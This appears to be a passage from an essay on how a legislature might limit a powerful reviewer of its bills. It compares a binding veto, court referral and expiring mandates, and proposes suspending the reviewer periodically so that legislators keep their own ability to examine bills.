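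A **binding veto** is the only design that reliably stops self-interested legislators who do not care about public criticism, but it also comes closest to the uncontrolled power that Rost fears. Limiting it to election law would not help much if the reviewer decided what counted as election law. The case for a binding veto is weak whether or not people can check the reviewer's findings. If they can, referral to a court provides much of the same protection and leaves the decision with people. If they cannot, legislators would have to obey an objection without knowing whether it was sound. Allowing 251 legislators to override the veto immediately would make it much less dangerous, but it would no longer stop the majority that wanted the cap.

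If the reviewer's role expires unless legislators renew it, a deadlock ends the role instead of preserving it. Suppose the 500 legislators split 250 to 250 over whether to keep the reviewer. A permanent reviewer would stay because the motion to abolish it would fail, while a reviewer with an expiring role would go because the motion to renew it would fail. No legislator has to understand the reviewer's reasoning for this to work, so expiry is one of the few limits that could still work despite a very large gap in ability.

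What should expire depends on the design. When a contract for private advice expires, the reviewer loses its access to legislators, but its past influence on them stays hidden. If public declarations expire after five years, old findings are less likely to become a settled reading of free speech. A binding veto that expires after two years amounts to a long delay, provided the reviewer cannot reissue it. Referrals could stop automatically when the reviewer's mandate ends, while the court continued to hear cases from citizens.

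An expiring mandate limits the reviewer only if the country can manage without it. A legislature that has closed its research offices may renew the mandate every time because it has no other way to examine bills. To prevent this, a legislature could suspend the reviewer for a few months before each renewal vote and have its own staff do the work. Members would then learn whether they could still assess a spending cap themselves and, if not, could rebuild their staff before the next vote.
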